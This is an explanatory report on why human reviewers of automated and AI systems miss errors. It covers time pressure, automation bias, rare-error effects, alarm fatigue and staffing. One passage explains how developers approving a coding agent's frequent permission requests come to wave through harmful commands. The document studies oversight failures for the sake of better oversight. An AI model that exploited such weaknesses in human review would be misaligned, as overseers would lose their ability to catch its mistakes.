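At the Zurich centre, the same controller had been alone during both the 2001 incident and the collision, which the BFU saw as a systemic weakness. But controllers had routinely worked alone on quiet nights for years, and safe nights don't get investigation reports. Suppose 90 out of 100 control centres leave one controller alone at night, and that this makes no difference to safety. An investigator who studied only night-time collisions would still find a lone controller in about nine out of ten of them.

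The BFU's account is stronger evidence than this comparison suggests, because the investigators relied on the sequence of events rather than a count. They could trace how the controller's attention moved from one workstation to the other while the conflict developed, and which tasks a colleague could have taken over. This makes a good case that thin staffing contributed to that collision. But it is little help in estimating the risk on an average night, which managers would need to know to decide whether a second controller is worth the cost.

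Failures that nobody complains about can also go unnoticed. Crashes are hard to miss, and people wrongly accused of fraud by an automated system tend to complain, but people who are overpaid have less reason to. Michigan's overpayments during the recession came to light because an auditor looked for them. A set of cases drawn from scandals will therefore include many false accusations and few overpayments, even if a system makes both errors equally often.

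Uber identified 18 operators who used their phones, but its managers mostly checked recordings after a report, so the number who did so without being reported is unknown. The managers could have estimated that number by watching a random sample of the recordings.

Records of thinner checking where no obvious disaster followed, such as the software company's logs, are harder to find than accident reports. Neither source isolates the effect of time on reviewers. Measuring that effect requires giving different reviewers different amounts of time on cases whose correct answers are already known.

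## Does time pressure make people accept wrong outputs?

Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2024) tested this fairly directly in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*. They asked members of the public to prescribe medicines to imaginary sick aliens. Participants saw each alien's symptoms and a set of rules linking symptoms to medicines, so a careful person could work out the best answer. Some also saw an AI's recommendation and a short explanation. The researchers set the AI to recommend the best medicine in 60% of cases, an acceptable but inferior one in 20%, and a wrong one in 20%. They measured overreliance, the share of wrong or inferior recommendations that a participant followed.

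In the larger of the two experiments, 316 people worked on puzzles for 20 minutes. Half had no timer. The other half had one that showed a suggested limit of 60 seconds per puzzle and turned red when the time was up, though they could keep working. Among people who saw the automated recommendation along with the puzzle, overreliance was 41% without the timer and 59% with it. Their average scores differed little, at 0.77 out of 1 without the timer and 0.74 with it.

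The score held up because most of the recommendations were good. Someone who follows a good recommendation without checking it still gets the right answer, and gets it sooner. A manager who looked only at average accuracy would see little wrong, even though reviewers were missing many more of the system's errors.

Working faster also exposes people to more errors. Participants took 76 seconds per puzzle without the timer and 41 with it, or about 16 and 29 puzzles in 20 minutes. Since 40% of the recommendations were flawed, a typical participant followed between two and three flawed recommendations in that time without the timer and about seven with it. The larger number of puzzles accounts for more of that increase than higher overreliance does.

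The smaller experiment, with 159 people, found no clear effect. Each participant alternated between five-minute blocks with and without a timer. Overreliance on advice shown first was 56% with the timer and 51% without it, a difference that could be due to chance. But people who had worked against the timer kept up much of their speed after it disappeared, so the later untimed blocks did not show how they would have behaved without pressure. The researchers therefore assigned each person to only one condition in the larger experiment.

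### Experts and the weight of advice

In the puzzles, participants could only accept the AI's answer or choose another. A reviewer who has to estimate a number can also move part of the way towards the system's figure. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Stuck on Suggestions* with 28 pathology experts, more than half of whom had over 15 years of experience. The experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in each of 20 tissue images. Pathologists do this routinely because some genetic tests work only if the sample contains enough tumour DNA. Two weeks later, they judged the same images again with an AI's estimate on the screen. In both rounds, they had a ten-second countdown for half of the images.

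Researchers measure how far people move towards a suggestion with the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Suppose an expert first estimates 20%, the AI says 40%, and the expert settles on 30%. The weight is (30 − 20) / (40 − 20) = 0.5. A weight of 0 means the expert ignored the AI, and 1 means the expert adopted its figure. The weight is negative if the expert moves away from the AI's figure.

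Rosbach and colleagues used a variant that always lies between 0 and 1. It gives the same result as the formula above whenever the final estimate falls between the first estimate and the advice. But it doesn't account for the direction of the change, so an expert who went from 20% down to 10% would score 0.25, the same as one who went from 20% up to 25%.

On this measure, the average weight rose from 0.48 without the countdown to 0.54 with it. This increase is not necessarily a mistake, because the experts' own judgement was less accurate under time pressure and so deserved less weight. Working alone, they were off by an average of 13.6 percentage points without the countdown and 15.3 points with it. With the AI, their average error was 11.7 points without the countdown and 12.2 points with it. Rosbach and colleagues note that a weight of about a half is generally reasonable if the advice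 is well intentioned and independent. Worryingly, the experts also moved towards the AI's poor estimates, although less than towards its better ones.

Experience mattered about as much as the countdown. The researchers sorted the experts into four bands by years of experience, and each higher band was associated with a weight about 0.06 lower. This suggests that replacing an experienced reviewer with a novice could increase reliance on the system even if the time per case stays the same.

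The researchers counted clear failures using a threshold of 25% tumour cells, which one method of DNA sequencing requires. In 38 of the 560 estimates made with the AI (about 7%), an expert who had been on the correct side of the threshold when working alone moved to the wrong side, where the AI's estimate also was. This rate was the same with and without the countdown, at 19 cases in 280 each. In another 29 cases, correct advice moved an expert to the correct side.

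The 7% is a share of all assisted estimates, including those where the AI was right, so the share of wrong advice that overturned a correct judgement must be higher. But some experts might have changed their estimates after two weeks even without the AI, and no group repeated the task unaided to show how often that happens.

The earlier example helps explain how the weight can rise while the number of overturned judgements stays the same. If the true figure is 20%, a weight of 0.48 moves the expert's estimate to 29.6%, and a weight of 0.54 moves it to 30.8%. Both estimates are on the wrong side of the threshold, so the higher weight increases the error without overturning another judgement.

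In the overturned cases, the average error was 19.4 percentage points without the countdown and 27.8 with it. Rosbach and colleagues conclude that time pressure made automation bias more severe. This is weak evidence, since each group had only 19 cases, the errors varied widely, and the researchers did not run a statistical test. Heavier reliance on the AI is also unlikely to explain the whole difference. *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues, 2024), an earlier paper on the same data, reports that the average weight given to the AI's figure in the overturned cases was 0.58 without the countdown and 0.65 with it. Even if the AI's figure were 100 points away from the expert's own, an extra weight of 0.07 would move the answer by only 7 points, less than the observed 8.4-point increase in error.

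### Why a hurried person may also ignore advice

Cao, Gomez and Huang (2023), in *How Time Pressure in Different Phases of Decision-Making Influences Human-AI Collaboration*, found that people were more likely to follow an AI when they had longer for their final decision. All participants made an initial decision before seeing the AI's suggestion. Swaroop and colleagues, summarising the results, report that this pattern usually held, and that cutting the time to look at the case beforehand had no consistent effect on reliance.

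People in a hurry may keep the answer they already have because changing one's mind takes time. That answer is the system's if they saw it first, and their own if they decided first. Psychologists call this pull of initial information anchoring. In the alien puzzles, the timer raised the share of flawed recommendations people followed from 41% to 59% when they saw the advice first, but only from 36% to 44% when they had to decide before seeing it. The pathology experts had also made their own judgement first, but two weeks earlier, and the AI's figure was already on the screen when they gave their second estimate.

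Two laboratory experiments on luggage screening also fit this explanation. Participants had either 4.5 or 9 seconds to inspect an X-ray image, and some had help from an automated system. When the system gave its advice before the inspection, people did worse with less time, whether or not they had help. When the advice came after the inspection, only the people without help did worse with less time. In most cases, people with help still did worse than the system would have done alone.

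Time pressure can also make people check less without making their answers worse, if they have advice from a reliable system. In *Understanding the Impact of Time Pressure and Automation Support*, Rieger and Manzey had people search for target letters in a simulated medical image and tracked their search through mouse movements. With less time, unaided participants got worse at telling whether a target was present, but those with a highly reliable system did not. Participants searched less when they were short of time, and also when they had the system's help. Rieger and Manzey interpret this as people following the system without checking it thoroughly. The aided participants' stable performance therefore depended on the system being right.

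The table sets out the experiments in which people judged a system's advice on individual cases and the order of advice is clear.

| Task | Time limits compared | When the advice appeared | Effect of less time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luggage X-rays | 9 and 4.5 seconds | Before the person's inspection | Worse performance |
| Luggage X-rays | 9 and 4.5 seconds | After the person's inspection | No drop in performance |
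| Alien puzzles, larger experiment | No timer and a recommended 60 seconds | With the puzzle | Overreliance rose from 41% to 59% |
| Alien puzzles, larger experiment | No timer and a recommended 60 seconds | After an initial decision | Overreliance rose from 36% to 44% |
| Tumour cell estimates | No countdown and 10 seconds | With the image, two weeks after an unaided estimate | About 7% of judgements overturned in both cases, but a higher weight of advice |

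Like the order of advice, the type of answer affects the result. Counting answers on the wrong side of a threshold misses smaller shifts towards the system's answer, which the weight of advice measures. Difficulty also matters, because people can check easy cases quickly and have less need to rely on the system. An average over easy and hard cases can therefore hide a problem with the hard ones.

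### Explanations and language models

In *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure*, Tatasciore and Loft tested whether showing people more of the basis for automated advice, known as transparency, makes up for having less time. Participants assigned unmanned vehicles to missions by accepting or rejecting the advice, and decided after either 25 or 12 seconds. With more transparency, they made better decisions about when to accept the advice and found the system easier to use. But they still did worse with 12 seconds than with 25, and high transparency did not reduce that loss.

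The problem is different with language models, because people can use them to do part of the thinking before they start on a task. Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026), in *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, gave 393 people a set of documents that varied in relevance, trustworthiness and viewpoint. Participants had either 10 or 30 minutes to reach a decision on a civic question and justify it in an essay. Some could use a chatbot throughout, some only in the first third of the time, some only in the last third, and some not at all.

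With 10 minutes, people who had the chatbot from the start wrote better essays than those who began alone. With 30 minutes, those who started with the chatbot wrote worse essays and remembered less of the documents. The extra 20 minutes substantially improved the essays of people who began alone but made little difference to the essays of the other group.

If this carries over to reviewing, giving reviewers more time may not help much while they still start from the machine's answer. But the experiment does not show whether participants accepted false statements from the chatbot, because the researchers scored the essays rather than responses to known errors. Participants rated their own critical thinking much the same in every group, so reviewers' own reports of how well they are coping may be unreliable.

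### Patent examiners with half the hours

In *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant*, Frakes and Wasserman (2014) followed US patent examiners over several years, through promotions that reduced the hours they had for each application. An examiner in artificial intelligence had 45.1 hours per application at GS-7, one of the lower pay grades, and 23.4 hours at GS-14. For compound tools, a simpler field, the hours fell from 19.7 to 10.2.

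The examiners reviewed applications from people, not outputs from an automated system, but the two jobs are alike in one important way. US law presumes that an application meets the requirements, so an examiner has to grant the patent unless they can give a reason to refuse it, just as a payment in the accounts office goes out at four o'clock unless the clerk stops it.

Frakes and Wasserman compared each examiner's decisions before and after promotions, using records of 1.4 million applications. Supervisors generally assigned applications at random within a technical group, so promoted examiners should not have received systematically better ones. Promotions did not follow years of service exactly, which helped the researchers separate the effect of less time from the effect of more experience.

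As an examiner's hours fell by about half, the share of applications granted rose by 9 to 19 percentage points. Examiners also searched less for earlier inventions and rejected fewer applications as obvious. These rejections often require piecing together several earlier documents, which takes more time than most other grounds for refusal. Their decline makes lack of time a more convincing explanation than a general change of attitude after promotion.

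It is harder to establish whether the extra patents were wrong. Frakes and Wasserman assume that examiners with enough time usually decide correctly. They also found that owners renewed the patents granted after these promotions less often and that other patents cited them less, which suggests lower quality but does not prove that any particular patent was invalid. The last two promotions also gave examiners more power to sign off decisions without a senior colleague. Earlier promotions cut the hours without changing that supervision, which gave the researchers a way to separate the effect of less time from the effect of less supervision. Frakes and Wasserman (2017) reached the same general conclusion in the peer-reviewed version.

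Naito extends the patent result to review in general. He hypothesizes that reviewers become more lenient when they have less time per item, but he has not tested this. The effect may depend on what happens if the reviewer does nothing. The patent office grants applications by default, but where a system rejects them unless someone intervenes, less time could lead to more wrong rejections.

### From seconds to months

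A countdown gives every case the same limit, whereas a short-staffed office has a pile of cases to get through. Rosbach and colleagues say this difference may be why the countdown did not increase the number of overturned judgements. A clerk with 150 invoices can spend ten minutes on one that looks odd and thirty seconds on many others. If she can tell which invoices need more time, she may catch more errors than a laboratory participant with a fixed limit.

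Other differences suggest that the experiments are too optimistic about how well people catch wrong outputs. Participants worked for minutes rather than months and did not have to explain delays to a manager. Those in the timed condition also had no other work waiting afterward. The AI in the alien puzzles gave flawed advice 40% of the time, while errors in many real systems are much rarer, which makes it harder to stay alert for them.

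In Swaroop and colleagues' smaller experiment, people learned to work fast within a few minutes and continued after the pressure had gone. This behaviour may be more relevant to understaffing than the experiment's result. If reviewers do the same during six months of shortage, they may keep working fast even after a new hire gives them more time. The experiment lasted less than an hour, so it cannot show how long such habits persist, but it suggests that an office should retest how well reviewers catch wrong outputs after its staffing recovers.

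The size of the cut also matters. The experiments on luggage and unmanned vehicles cut the time by about half. In the accounts office, losing one of three clerks cut the time per invoice by a third, from three minutes to two. The patent study is more informative about smaller cuts, since each step up in pay grade reduced the allotted hours by roughly 10 to 15%. There is still no equivalent study of reviewers checking the same automated system over months with different amounts of time.

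### Deciding before seeing the advice

Hurried people may tend to keep the answer they already have, so an organisation can ask reviewers to commit to their own judgement before they see the system's. In Swaroop and colleagues' larger experiment, this reduced overreliance under time pressure from 59% to 44%. It also increased the average time per puzzle from 41 to 55 seconds.

Deciding first would add about 23 minutes over 100 puzzles. If 40 of the recommendations were flawed, it would prevent people from following six of them, which works out to nearly four extra minutes for each one avoided. That could be worthwhile to avoid a wrong diagnosis but not a small billing error. However, a person who avoids the AI's wrong answer may still choose another wrong one, and the average score rose only from 0.74 to 0.76, a difference that could be due to chance.

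Without the timer, the order of advice made no reliable difference to overreliance or to the time taken. Deciding first was therefore most useful under time pressure, when the extra seconds are hardest to find. Deciding first can also remove much of the benefit of automating. If the clerk has to read each invoice and enter the amount before seeing the software's figure, the office is paying for manual entry again. The method also does not work if the system acts by itself, unless the office holds its actions for review.

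It also offers little protection when the person and the system make the same mistake, because a reviewer who has just written down a wrong answer may take the system's agreement as confirmation. Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues (2024), in *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right*, studied this using the same experimental design with 28 pathology experts. Experts relied more on the AI when its estimate was close to their own mistaken one. The countdown seemed to weaken this tendency, even though it raised reliance on the AI overall.

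Swaroop and colleagues' data suggest that organisations could save time by requiring an independent decision only for some people and cases. They gave one group a random mix of puzzles with no advice, advice first, and advice after an initial decision. Among the half of participants who relied on the AI most, accuracy on hard puzzles under time pressure was 55% with advice first and 70% when they decided first. On easy puzzles, the order made little difference to their accuracy, and they were faster with advice first. The other half gained little from deciding first. This was an exploratory analysis of a small group, but people's overreliance in the first half of the session predicted their overreliance in the second, so an organisation could use past decisions to identify who needs the extra step.

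In the accounts office, the clerk has two minutes for each of 150 invoices. If deciding first takes a third longer, as it did in the timed puzzles, doing it for every invoice would add 100 minutes to her day. Doing it only for the 30 hardest to read would add 20 minutes.

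## Why do busy people miss rare failures and dismiss true alarms?

Reviewers also miss errors when nobody sets them a time limit. Their detection rate can fall because they become worse at telling wrong outputs from correct ones, or because they still see the difference but want stronger evidence before they call something an error. The accounts clerk might no longer notice that £7,150 is a lot for this supplier, or she might notice and decide that it is probably fine.

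Psychologists separate the two with signal detection theory, which assumes that every case gives the reviewer some level of suspicion. Wrong invoices look more suspicious on average than correct ones, but the two groups overlap. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations. The criterion is the level of suspicion at which the reviewer acts. Researchers calculate sensitivity from two rates:

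d′ = z(share of wrong outputs flagged) − z(share of correct outputs flagged)

Here z converts a share into a position on a bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 84% about 1 and 16% about −1.

Suppose 20 of 1,000 invoices are wrong. The clerk starts with a d′ of 2 and holds every invoice that looks at least one standard deviation more suspicious than the average correct one. She might then raise this criterion to two standard deviations, or her d′ might fall to 1 while the criterion stays the same.

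| | Wrong invoices held, out of 20 | Correct invoices held, out of 980 |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 17 | 155 |
| She demands stronger evidence | 10 | 22 |
| She sees less | 10 | 155 |

The clerk's detection rate drops to 50% either way, and only the number of wrong overrides shows which change has happened. A sharper scan of the invoice might help if she is seeing less, but it would do little if she has seen the discrepancy and explained it away.

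Demanding stronger evidence can also be sensible. It cuts her total mistakes from 158 to 32, because correct invoices are far more common than wrong ones. It is the worse choice only if paying a wrong invoice costs more than about 20 times as much as holding a correct one.

### Watching a system while doing other work

The classic experiment on complacency, reported in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993), used a simple flight simulator. The 40 participants steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automatic routine detected malfunctions, and they had to spot the ones it missed. For some participants, the share of malfunctions the routine caught stayed constant, at a low or a high level. For others, it switched between low and high every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, people with the constant routine were much worse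 at noticing its failures than people with the changing one.

When monitoring was their only task, participants caught the failures very efficiently, and changes in reliability made no difference. The sessions lasted 30 minutes, about as long as Bainbridge thought people could keep watching a quiet display, so the result does not show that people could monitor all day, even with nothing else to do.

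The experiment suggests that a staff shortage can cause missed errors even when the time per case stays the same, if the person checking is given a second task. An office that loses its receptionist may ask the clerk to answer the phone while the payments go out. Uber did something similar in Tempe when it had the person behind the wheel take notes as well.

People can also check information without taking it in. In *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) had engineering students look after a simulated life-support system for a space capsule, along with two smaller tasks. An automated aid diagnosed faults, and the students could check its diagnosis by clicking on hidden readings, so the researchers could record which ones each student opened. In the first experiment, 18 students followed the aid's first wrong diagnosis. Seven had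 skipped some of the readings needed to check it, but the other 11 had opened them all.

To find out why, the researchers ran a second experiment with 88 students and stopped the simulation straight after the wrong diagnosis. Eleven students had followed it, five of them after opening every necessary reading. Four of those five could not correctly report what they had seen. Three remembered a normal nitrogen flow, which would have fitted the aid's diagnosis, but the flow on the screen was far too low. The numbers are small, but they suggest that managers can't treat a record of opened files as proof of checking.

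Seeing the aid fail once at the beginning made students much less likely to follow its wrong diagnosis later. Two of these 44 students followed it, compared with nine of the 44 who had never seen the aid fail. In the longer sessions, students' trust in the aid recovered over the next 20 or so correct diagnoses, but they kept checking it more thoroughly. This is one argument for seeded errors, although the sessions lasted two hours at most.

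### Does a heavier mental load make it worse?

If busy people miss errors because their minds are full, they should miss more in complicated cases. Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017), in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, tested this with 120 medical students, who prescribed medicines for nine imaginary patients. Each patient's list of medicines contained one that was dangerous for them. The prescribing software gave correct warnings for three patients and no warnings for another three. For the last three, it missed the dangerous medicine and warned against a safe one.

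Without warnings, students missed the dangerous medicine in 49% of scenarios. Correct warnings reduced this to 8%, and faulty ones raised it to 78%. Students also left out the safe medicine in 64% of scenarios with a false warning. The researchers had told them that the software was occasionally wrong and that they should always check its built-in drug reference.

The 78% figure is hard to interpret because the faulty software failed to flag the dangerous medicine and gave a false warning at the same time. Students may have assumed the medicine was safe because the software didn't flag it, or they may have dealt with the false warning and assumed they had found the problem.

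The complexity of the scenario made little difference. With faulty warnings, students missed 79% of the dangerous medicines in scenarios with six pieces of information and three medicines, and 75% in scenarios with 17 pieces of information and eight medicines. They also missed 79% when interrupted with a dose calculation. But a single interruption is mild compared with what happens on a hospital ward, and it came only when a student opened the drug reference, so the analysis left out students who never opened it.

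The students' errors were more closely related to how much they checked. *Reduced Verification of Medication Alerts Increases Prescribing Errors* (Lyell, Magrabi and Coiera, 2019), a further analysis of the experiment, found that less checking was associated with more prescribing errors when the software was wrong.

These results are compatible with those from the flight simulator. Parasuraman and colleagues gave people several tasks at once, whereas the medical students had one task that was sometimes harder. A shortage of staff or time can produce both situations, and on this evidence competing tasks are the greater worry. The comparison is loose, though, because the two experiments differed in almost everything else.

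Experts also follow wrong advice. In *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious disease medicine, Sánchez cites an experiment in which radiologists classified mammograms much less accurately when given wrong suggestions that they believed came from an AI program. He also reports a separate trial in which a model's mistakes misled doctors even though they had training in AI literacy. He treats results from simulated reading sessions as signals that need confirmation, because radiologists in an experiment know that no patient will be harmed.

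Doctors in another study cited in *Black Box Warning* accepted a computer's incorrect diagnosis of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, in a quarter of cases. In 10%, this led to unnecessary treatment with heart-rhythm drugs and blood thinners.

### When errors are rare

In the prescribing experiment, the software was wrong for half of the patients it gave advice on. Most organisations would never buy such a system, so their reviewers instead have the difficult task of looking for errors that hardly ever occur.

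Wolfe and colleagues had people search for targets in images. When the share of images with a target was cut from 50% to 1%, the share of targets that people missed rose from 7% to 30%, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. In 1,000 images, that would mean missing 35 of 500 targets at the higher rate and 3 of 10 at the lower one. Missed targets became only about 12 times rarer, even though targets became 50 times rarer. If checking an automated system works the same way, people miss fewer errors in total when the system is more accurate, but that number falls by a smaller proportion than the system's error rate.

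Even trained radiologists and airport security officers show the effect, and drivers are less likely to notice hazards that have become rare (*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* lists the studies). *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites miss rates as high as 30% for radiologists and 95% for baggage screeners, but rarity is only one possible reason for those rates.

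Most of the change seems to be in the criterion. In *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Each compared a search with rare targets (at most 30% of trials) to one with targets in about half of the trials. When targets were rare, people demanded much stronger evidence before reporting one. The criterion shifted by an average of 1.80 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 1.46 to 2.14). Sensitivity differed by 0.13, with an interval that includes zero. On average, people searching for rare targets resemble the clerk in the second row of the table rather than the third.

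The true shift may be smaller than reported. Small studies found larger effects than big ones, which can happen when journals favour striking results, and fewer than half of the roughly 140 eligible comparisons had usable data. In most of the experiments, targets appeared in 2 to 5% of trials, whereas cancer appears in about 0.5% of screening mammograms. Mitroff and Biggs, in *The ultra-rare-item effect*, used millions of trials to study much rarer targets and concluded that searches for them are highly prone to error.

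A person can miss a rare target by needing too much evidence before counting something as one, or by giving up the search too soon. The second explanation does not fit someone who watches a screen continuously and never finishes a search. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2024) studied people monitoring a moving display and favour the first explanation for that task (*Activation thresholds, not quitting thresholds, account for the low prevalence effect*). In jobs like the test driver's, requiring a minimum looking time would not reduce the evidence people need before they count something as a target.

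Understaffing does not appear to be the root cause. Caruso and colleagues found that the shift did not differ reliably between experiments with short, longer or no time limits, or between professionals and novices. They caution that tasks with strict time limits are often simpler in other respects, which could hide an effect. But wrong invoices would be just as rare after hiring a third clerk, and she would soon learn to expect correct ones.

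### What reviewers find out afterwards

The rare-target effect was larger in experiments where people learned after every trial whether they had been right. Caruso and colleagues suggest that people learn how rare targets are when their "nothing there" answers are constantly confirmed. Without feedback, people who keep answering "nothing there" may start to doubt themselves and become more willing to report a target. Laboratory studies may therefore exaggerate the effect for jobs in which people seldom learn whether they were right.

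Reviewers often hear more about one kind of error than the other. If the clerk holds a payment that turns out to be correct, the supplier rings to complain. If she approves a wrong one, she may never hear about it. Nearly all her feedback is therefore about wrong overrides, which gives her a reason to raise her criterion further. The search experiments did not reproduce this arrangement, but in one that Caruso and colleagues describe, researchers did the reverse. They exaggerated how many cancers people had missed in a mammogram search, and people began to report too many.

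Other remedies have mostly disappointed. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempts by Wolfe and colleagues, which included forcing people to respond more slowly, mixing in more common targets, and having two people search together. Only one of the seven, short bursts of frequent targets with feedback, raised detection of rare targets, and it also raised false alarms. Both increases would be expected if the bursts lowered people's criterion without helping them see better. Caruso and colleagues cite other work in which a forced delay did reduce the shift, so slowing people down may still help.

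The pairs' failure suggests that adding a reviewer may not solve the problem. However, these pairs searched together, and two people who judge each case separately, without knowing each other's answer, might do better.

### Tiredness, breaks and rotation

Short-staffed organisations also ask people to work longer, but in one test people checked the system's advice more carefully when tired than when rested. Thirty-two engineering students ran the simulated life-support system once by day and once in the early morning, after more than 20 hours awake. At night they spent longer checking the aid's diagnoses (22.7 seconds on average, against 19.6 by day) and opened more of the necessary readings. Seven of the 16 students who met the aid's first wrong diagnosis by day followed it, compared with one of the 16 who met it at night.

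The tired students seem to have known that they were impaired and tried harder. The extra effort slowed their responses on a secondary task, and those with the most highly automated aid had more trouble at night when they had to work without it. They had to keep this up for only one night. A reviewer in her fourth month of double shifts may be unable to make the same effort, and may no longer notice that she is tired.

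Breaks and rotation address a different problem, the decline in attention during a long watch. In the flight simulator, problems with the constant routine appeared after about 20 minutes, which suggests that people who monitor a system alongside other work should swap tasks at least that often. This is an extrapolation, because Parasuraman and colleagues did not test breaks. Rotation probably helps less with catching rare errors, because the next reviewer expects them to be just as rare.

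Rotation also has a drawback when the reviewer must know what has been going on. Whoever takes over needs time to get a feel for the situation, as Bainbridge's process operators did, so swapping every 20 minutes would mean at least a short handover each time. This hardly matters when the reviewer is checking separate invoices.

A break protects the person who takes it, but checking suffers if no qualified replacement steps in, as happened at Zurich. An organisation with too few reviewers therefore has to either keep tired people working or leave screens unattended.

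### When most alarms are false

Many systems raise an alarm when something needs attention so that people don't have to watch continuously. If the problem is rare, most alarms will be false even when the detector is good.

If 2% of 1,000 hospital patients are seriously ill, 20 are seriously ill and 980 are not. Suppose an alarm detects 80% of the ill patients (its sensitivity) and stays silent for 90% of the others (its specificity). It goes off for 16 of the ill patients and misses four. It also goes off for 10% of the others, or 98 patients. A nurse therefore gets 114 alarms, of which only 16, or 14%, are true.

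For her, six out of seven alarms lead nowhere. *Deciding with the machine*, a commentary on nursing, illustrates the result with a nurse who receives her third sepsis alert of the night for a patient she considers stable. After dozens of false alerts in previous weeks, she dismisses it by reflex. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, so a true alert matters a great deal. The scene is only an illustration, but it shows the same change of criterion as in the search experiments. The nurse has learned that true alerts are rare, so a new one does little to change her judgment.

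Some real systems are far less accurate than the alarm in the example. Sánchez describes a sepsis model that hospitals were already using when an independent evaluation found that its area under the curve, a common measure of discrimination, was 0.63. This means that the model gives a randomly chosen ill patient a higher risk score than a randomly chosen healthy one 63% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The alarm in the example would score about 0.93, if the levels of suspicion for ill and healthy patients follow bell curves of equal width. On the same assumption, a model with a score of 0.63 would raise about 630 false alarms in order to detect 16 of the 20 ill patients, or roughly 40 for each true alarm.

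Prescribing software has a similar problem. *A qualitative study of prescribing errors among multi-professional prescribers* reports that the prescribers interviewed found excessive alerts disruptive, and it describes the evidence on the right number of alerts as weak. The medical students in the experiment by Lyell and colleagues overrode only 8% of the correct warnings, but they had seen just a few warnings and had not spent months receiving useless ones.

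*Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (Strong, Rogers and colleagues, 2026), a review of 140 studies of clinicians working with AI, found that frequent false alarms added to the work of reviewing. Most of the studies reported benefits from AI overall, often in controlled settings, so false alarms reduce that benefit where they occur but are not a flaw of every system.

When software agents ask for permission before they act, the share of requests that point to real danger can be even smaller than the share of alarms that do. An alarm goes off because the system has detected something, but if a coding agent has to ask before every command, the request itself doesn't indicate whether the command is dangerous. Suppose the agent asks 200 times a day and one request in 1,000 would do damage. The developer would approve harmless commands for five days, on average, before a harmful one came up,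 and it would look much like the others. Developers who restrict an agent in advance and let it ask only about commands outside those limits would see fewer requests, and a larger share of them would deserve attention.

Fewer alarms can also mean more ill patients found. Suppose the nurse has time to examine 60 patients properly and picks them at random from the 114 alarms. She will reach about eight of the 16 ill ones. If the hospital makes the alarm stricter, so that it detects 14 ill patients instead of 16, false alarms fall from 98 to about 54 on the bell-curve assumption. Her 60 examinations now cover most of the 68 alarms and reach about 12 ill patients. The stricter alarm is therefore better for a ward that cannot follow up every alert, though the original would be better if there were enough nurses to do so.

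### What a high dismissal rate means

Hospitals can easily count how many alerts their staff dismiss, but a high dismissal rate doesn't by itself show negligence. When 98 of 114 alerts are false alarms, a nurse who never made a mistake would still dismiss 86% of them.

A nurse who dismissed 98 alarms at random, without checking any patients, would have the same dismissal rate as the best possible reviewer, but she would dismiss about 14 of the 16 true alarms. The dismissal rate therefore cannot show whether a nurse is checking alarms at all.

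Staff can be right to dismiss a true alarm. A sepsis alert may be correct, but if the patient is already on antibiotics for sepsis, the nurse has nothing more to do. A low dismissal rate also doesn't show that oversight is working if people obey false alarms, as the medical students did when they withheld safe medicines.

To tell good dismissals from bad ones, the hospital has to find out what happened to the patients. Each month it could take a random sample of dismissed alerts and have a doctor check the records for signs that the patient was ill. A sample of 30 from the 98 dismissals would contain about four ill patients if the nurse had dismissed alerts at random, and none if the nurse were faultless.

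## How many people does a given volume of checking need?

Reviewers can check every output properly only if the checks fit into their working hours. Naito writes this limit as *V* × *L* ≤ *C*, where *V* is the number of outputs in a period, *L* is the time a proper check takes, and *C* is the review capacity.

Suppose an insurer's software assesses 600 claims a day and a proper check takes 6 minutes. The insurer needs 60 hours of checking a day, but its eight reviewers have 6 usable hours each after breaks and meetings, or 48 hours in total. If they check every claim, they can spend 4.8 minutes on each, or 3.6 minutes when two reviewers are absent.

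The effect on errors depends on how much a shorter check misses. For this example, assume that a check of *t* minutes catches a share of errors equal to 1 − e^(−0.3*t*), so a two-minute check catches 45% and a six-minute check catches 83%. Assume also that the software gets 2% of claims wrong, or 12 a day.

| Reviewers present | Review hours | Utilisation | Minutes per claim | Errors missed per day |
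|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60 | 1.00 | 6.0 | 2.0 |
| 8 | 48 | 1.25 | 4.8 | 2.8 |
| 6 | 36 | 1.67 | 3.6 | 4.1 |

On this curve, cutting the time per claim by 40%, from 6 minutes to 3.6, doubles the number of missed errors. The curve's shape and the 0.3 are assumptions, but an insurer could estimate its own curve by planting errors in claims and varying how long reviewers have to find them.

### Why reviewers need spare time

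Ten reviewers have exactly the 60 hours that the checks require, but that is enough only if claims arrive at an even pace and every check takes six minutes. In practice, several claims may arrive together and then none for a while. Reviewers cannot save idle minutes for the next rush, so a team with no spare time falls behind and never fully catches up.

Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, use a standard result from queueing theory for the average wait before a single reviewer starts on a task:

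average wait = *ρ* / (1 − *ρ*) × (1 + *c*²) / 2 × average service time

Here *ρ* is utilisation, the service time is how long the task takes, and *c*² measures how much that time varies. If every task takes equally long, *c*² is 0. In the simplest textbook queue, *c*² is 1, and the average wait is 4 service times at 80% utilisation and 19 at 95%. If checks average six minutes, those waits are 24 minutes and almost two hours.

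A shared queue shortens these waits considerably. If ten reviewers each take the next claim from a single list, the equivalent formula gives an average wait of about 10 minutes at 95% utilisation and about one minute at 80%. But sharing does not help when the team has no spare time.

How much spare time the insurer needs depends on how long a claim can wait. If claims can wait until the next day, it needs little more than ten reviewers at work. If customers expect an answer within minutes, it might want twelve, which lowers utilisation to 83%. It also has to employ more reviewers than it needs on a given day, because some will be ill or on holiday.

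### A model of reviewers under pressure

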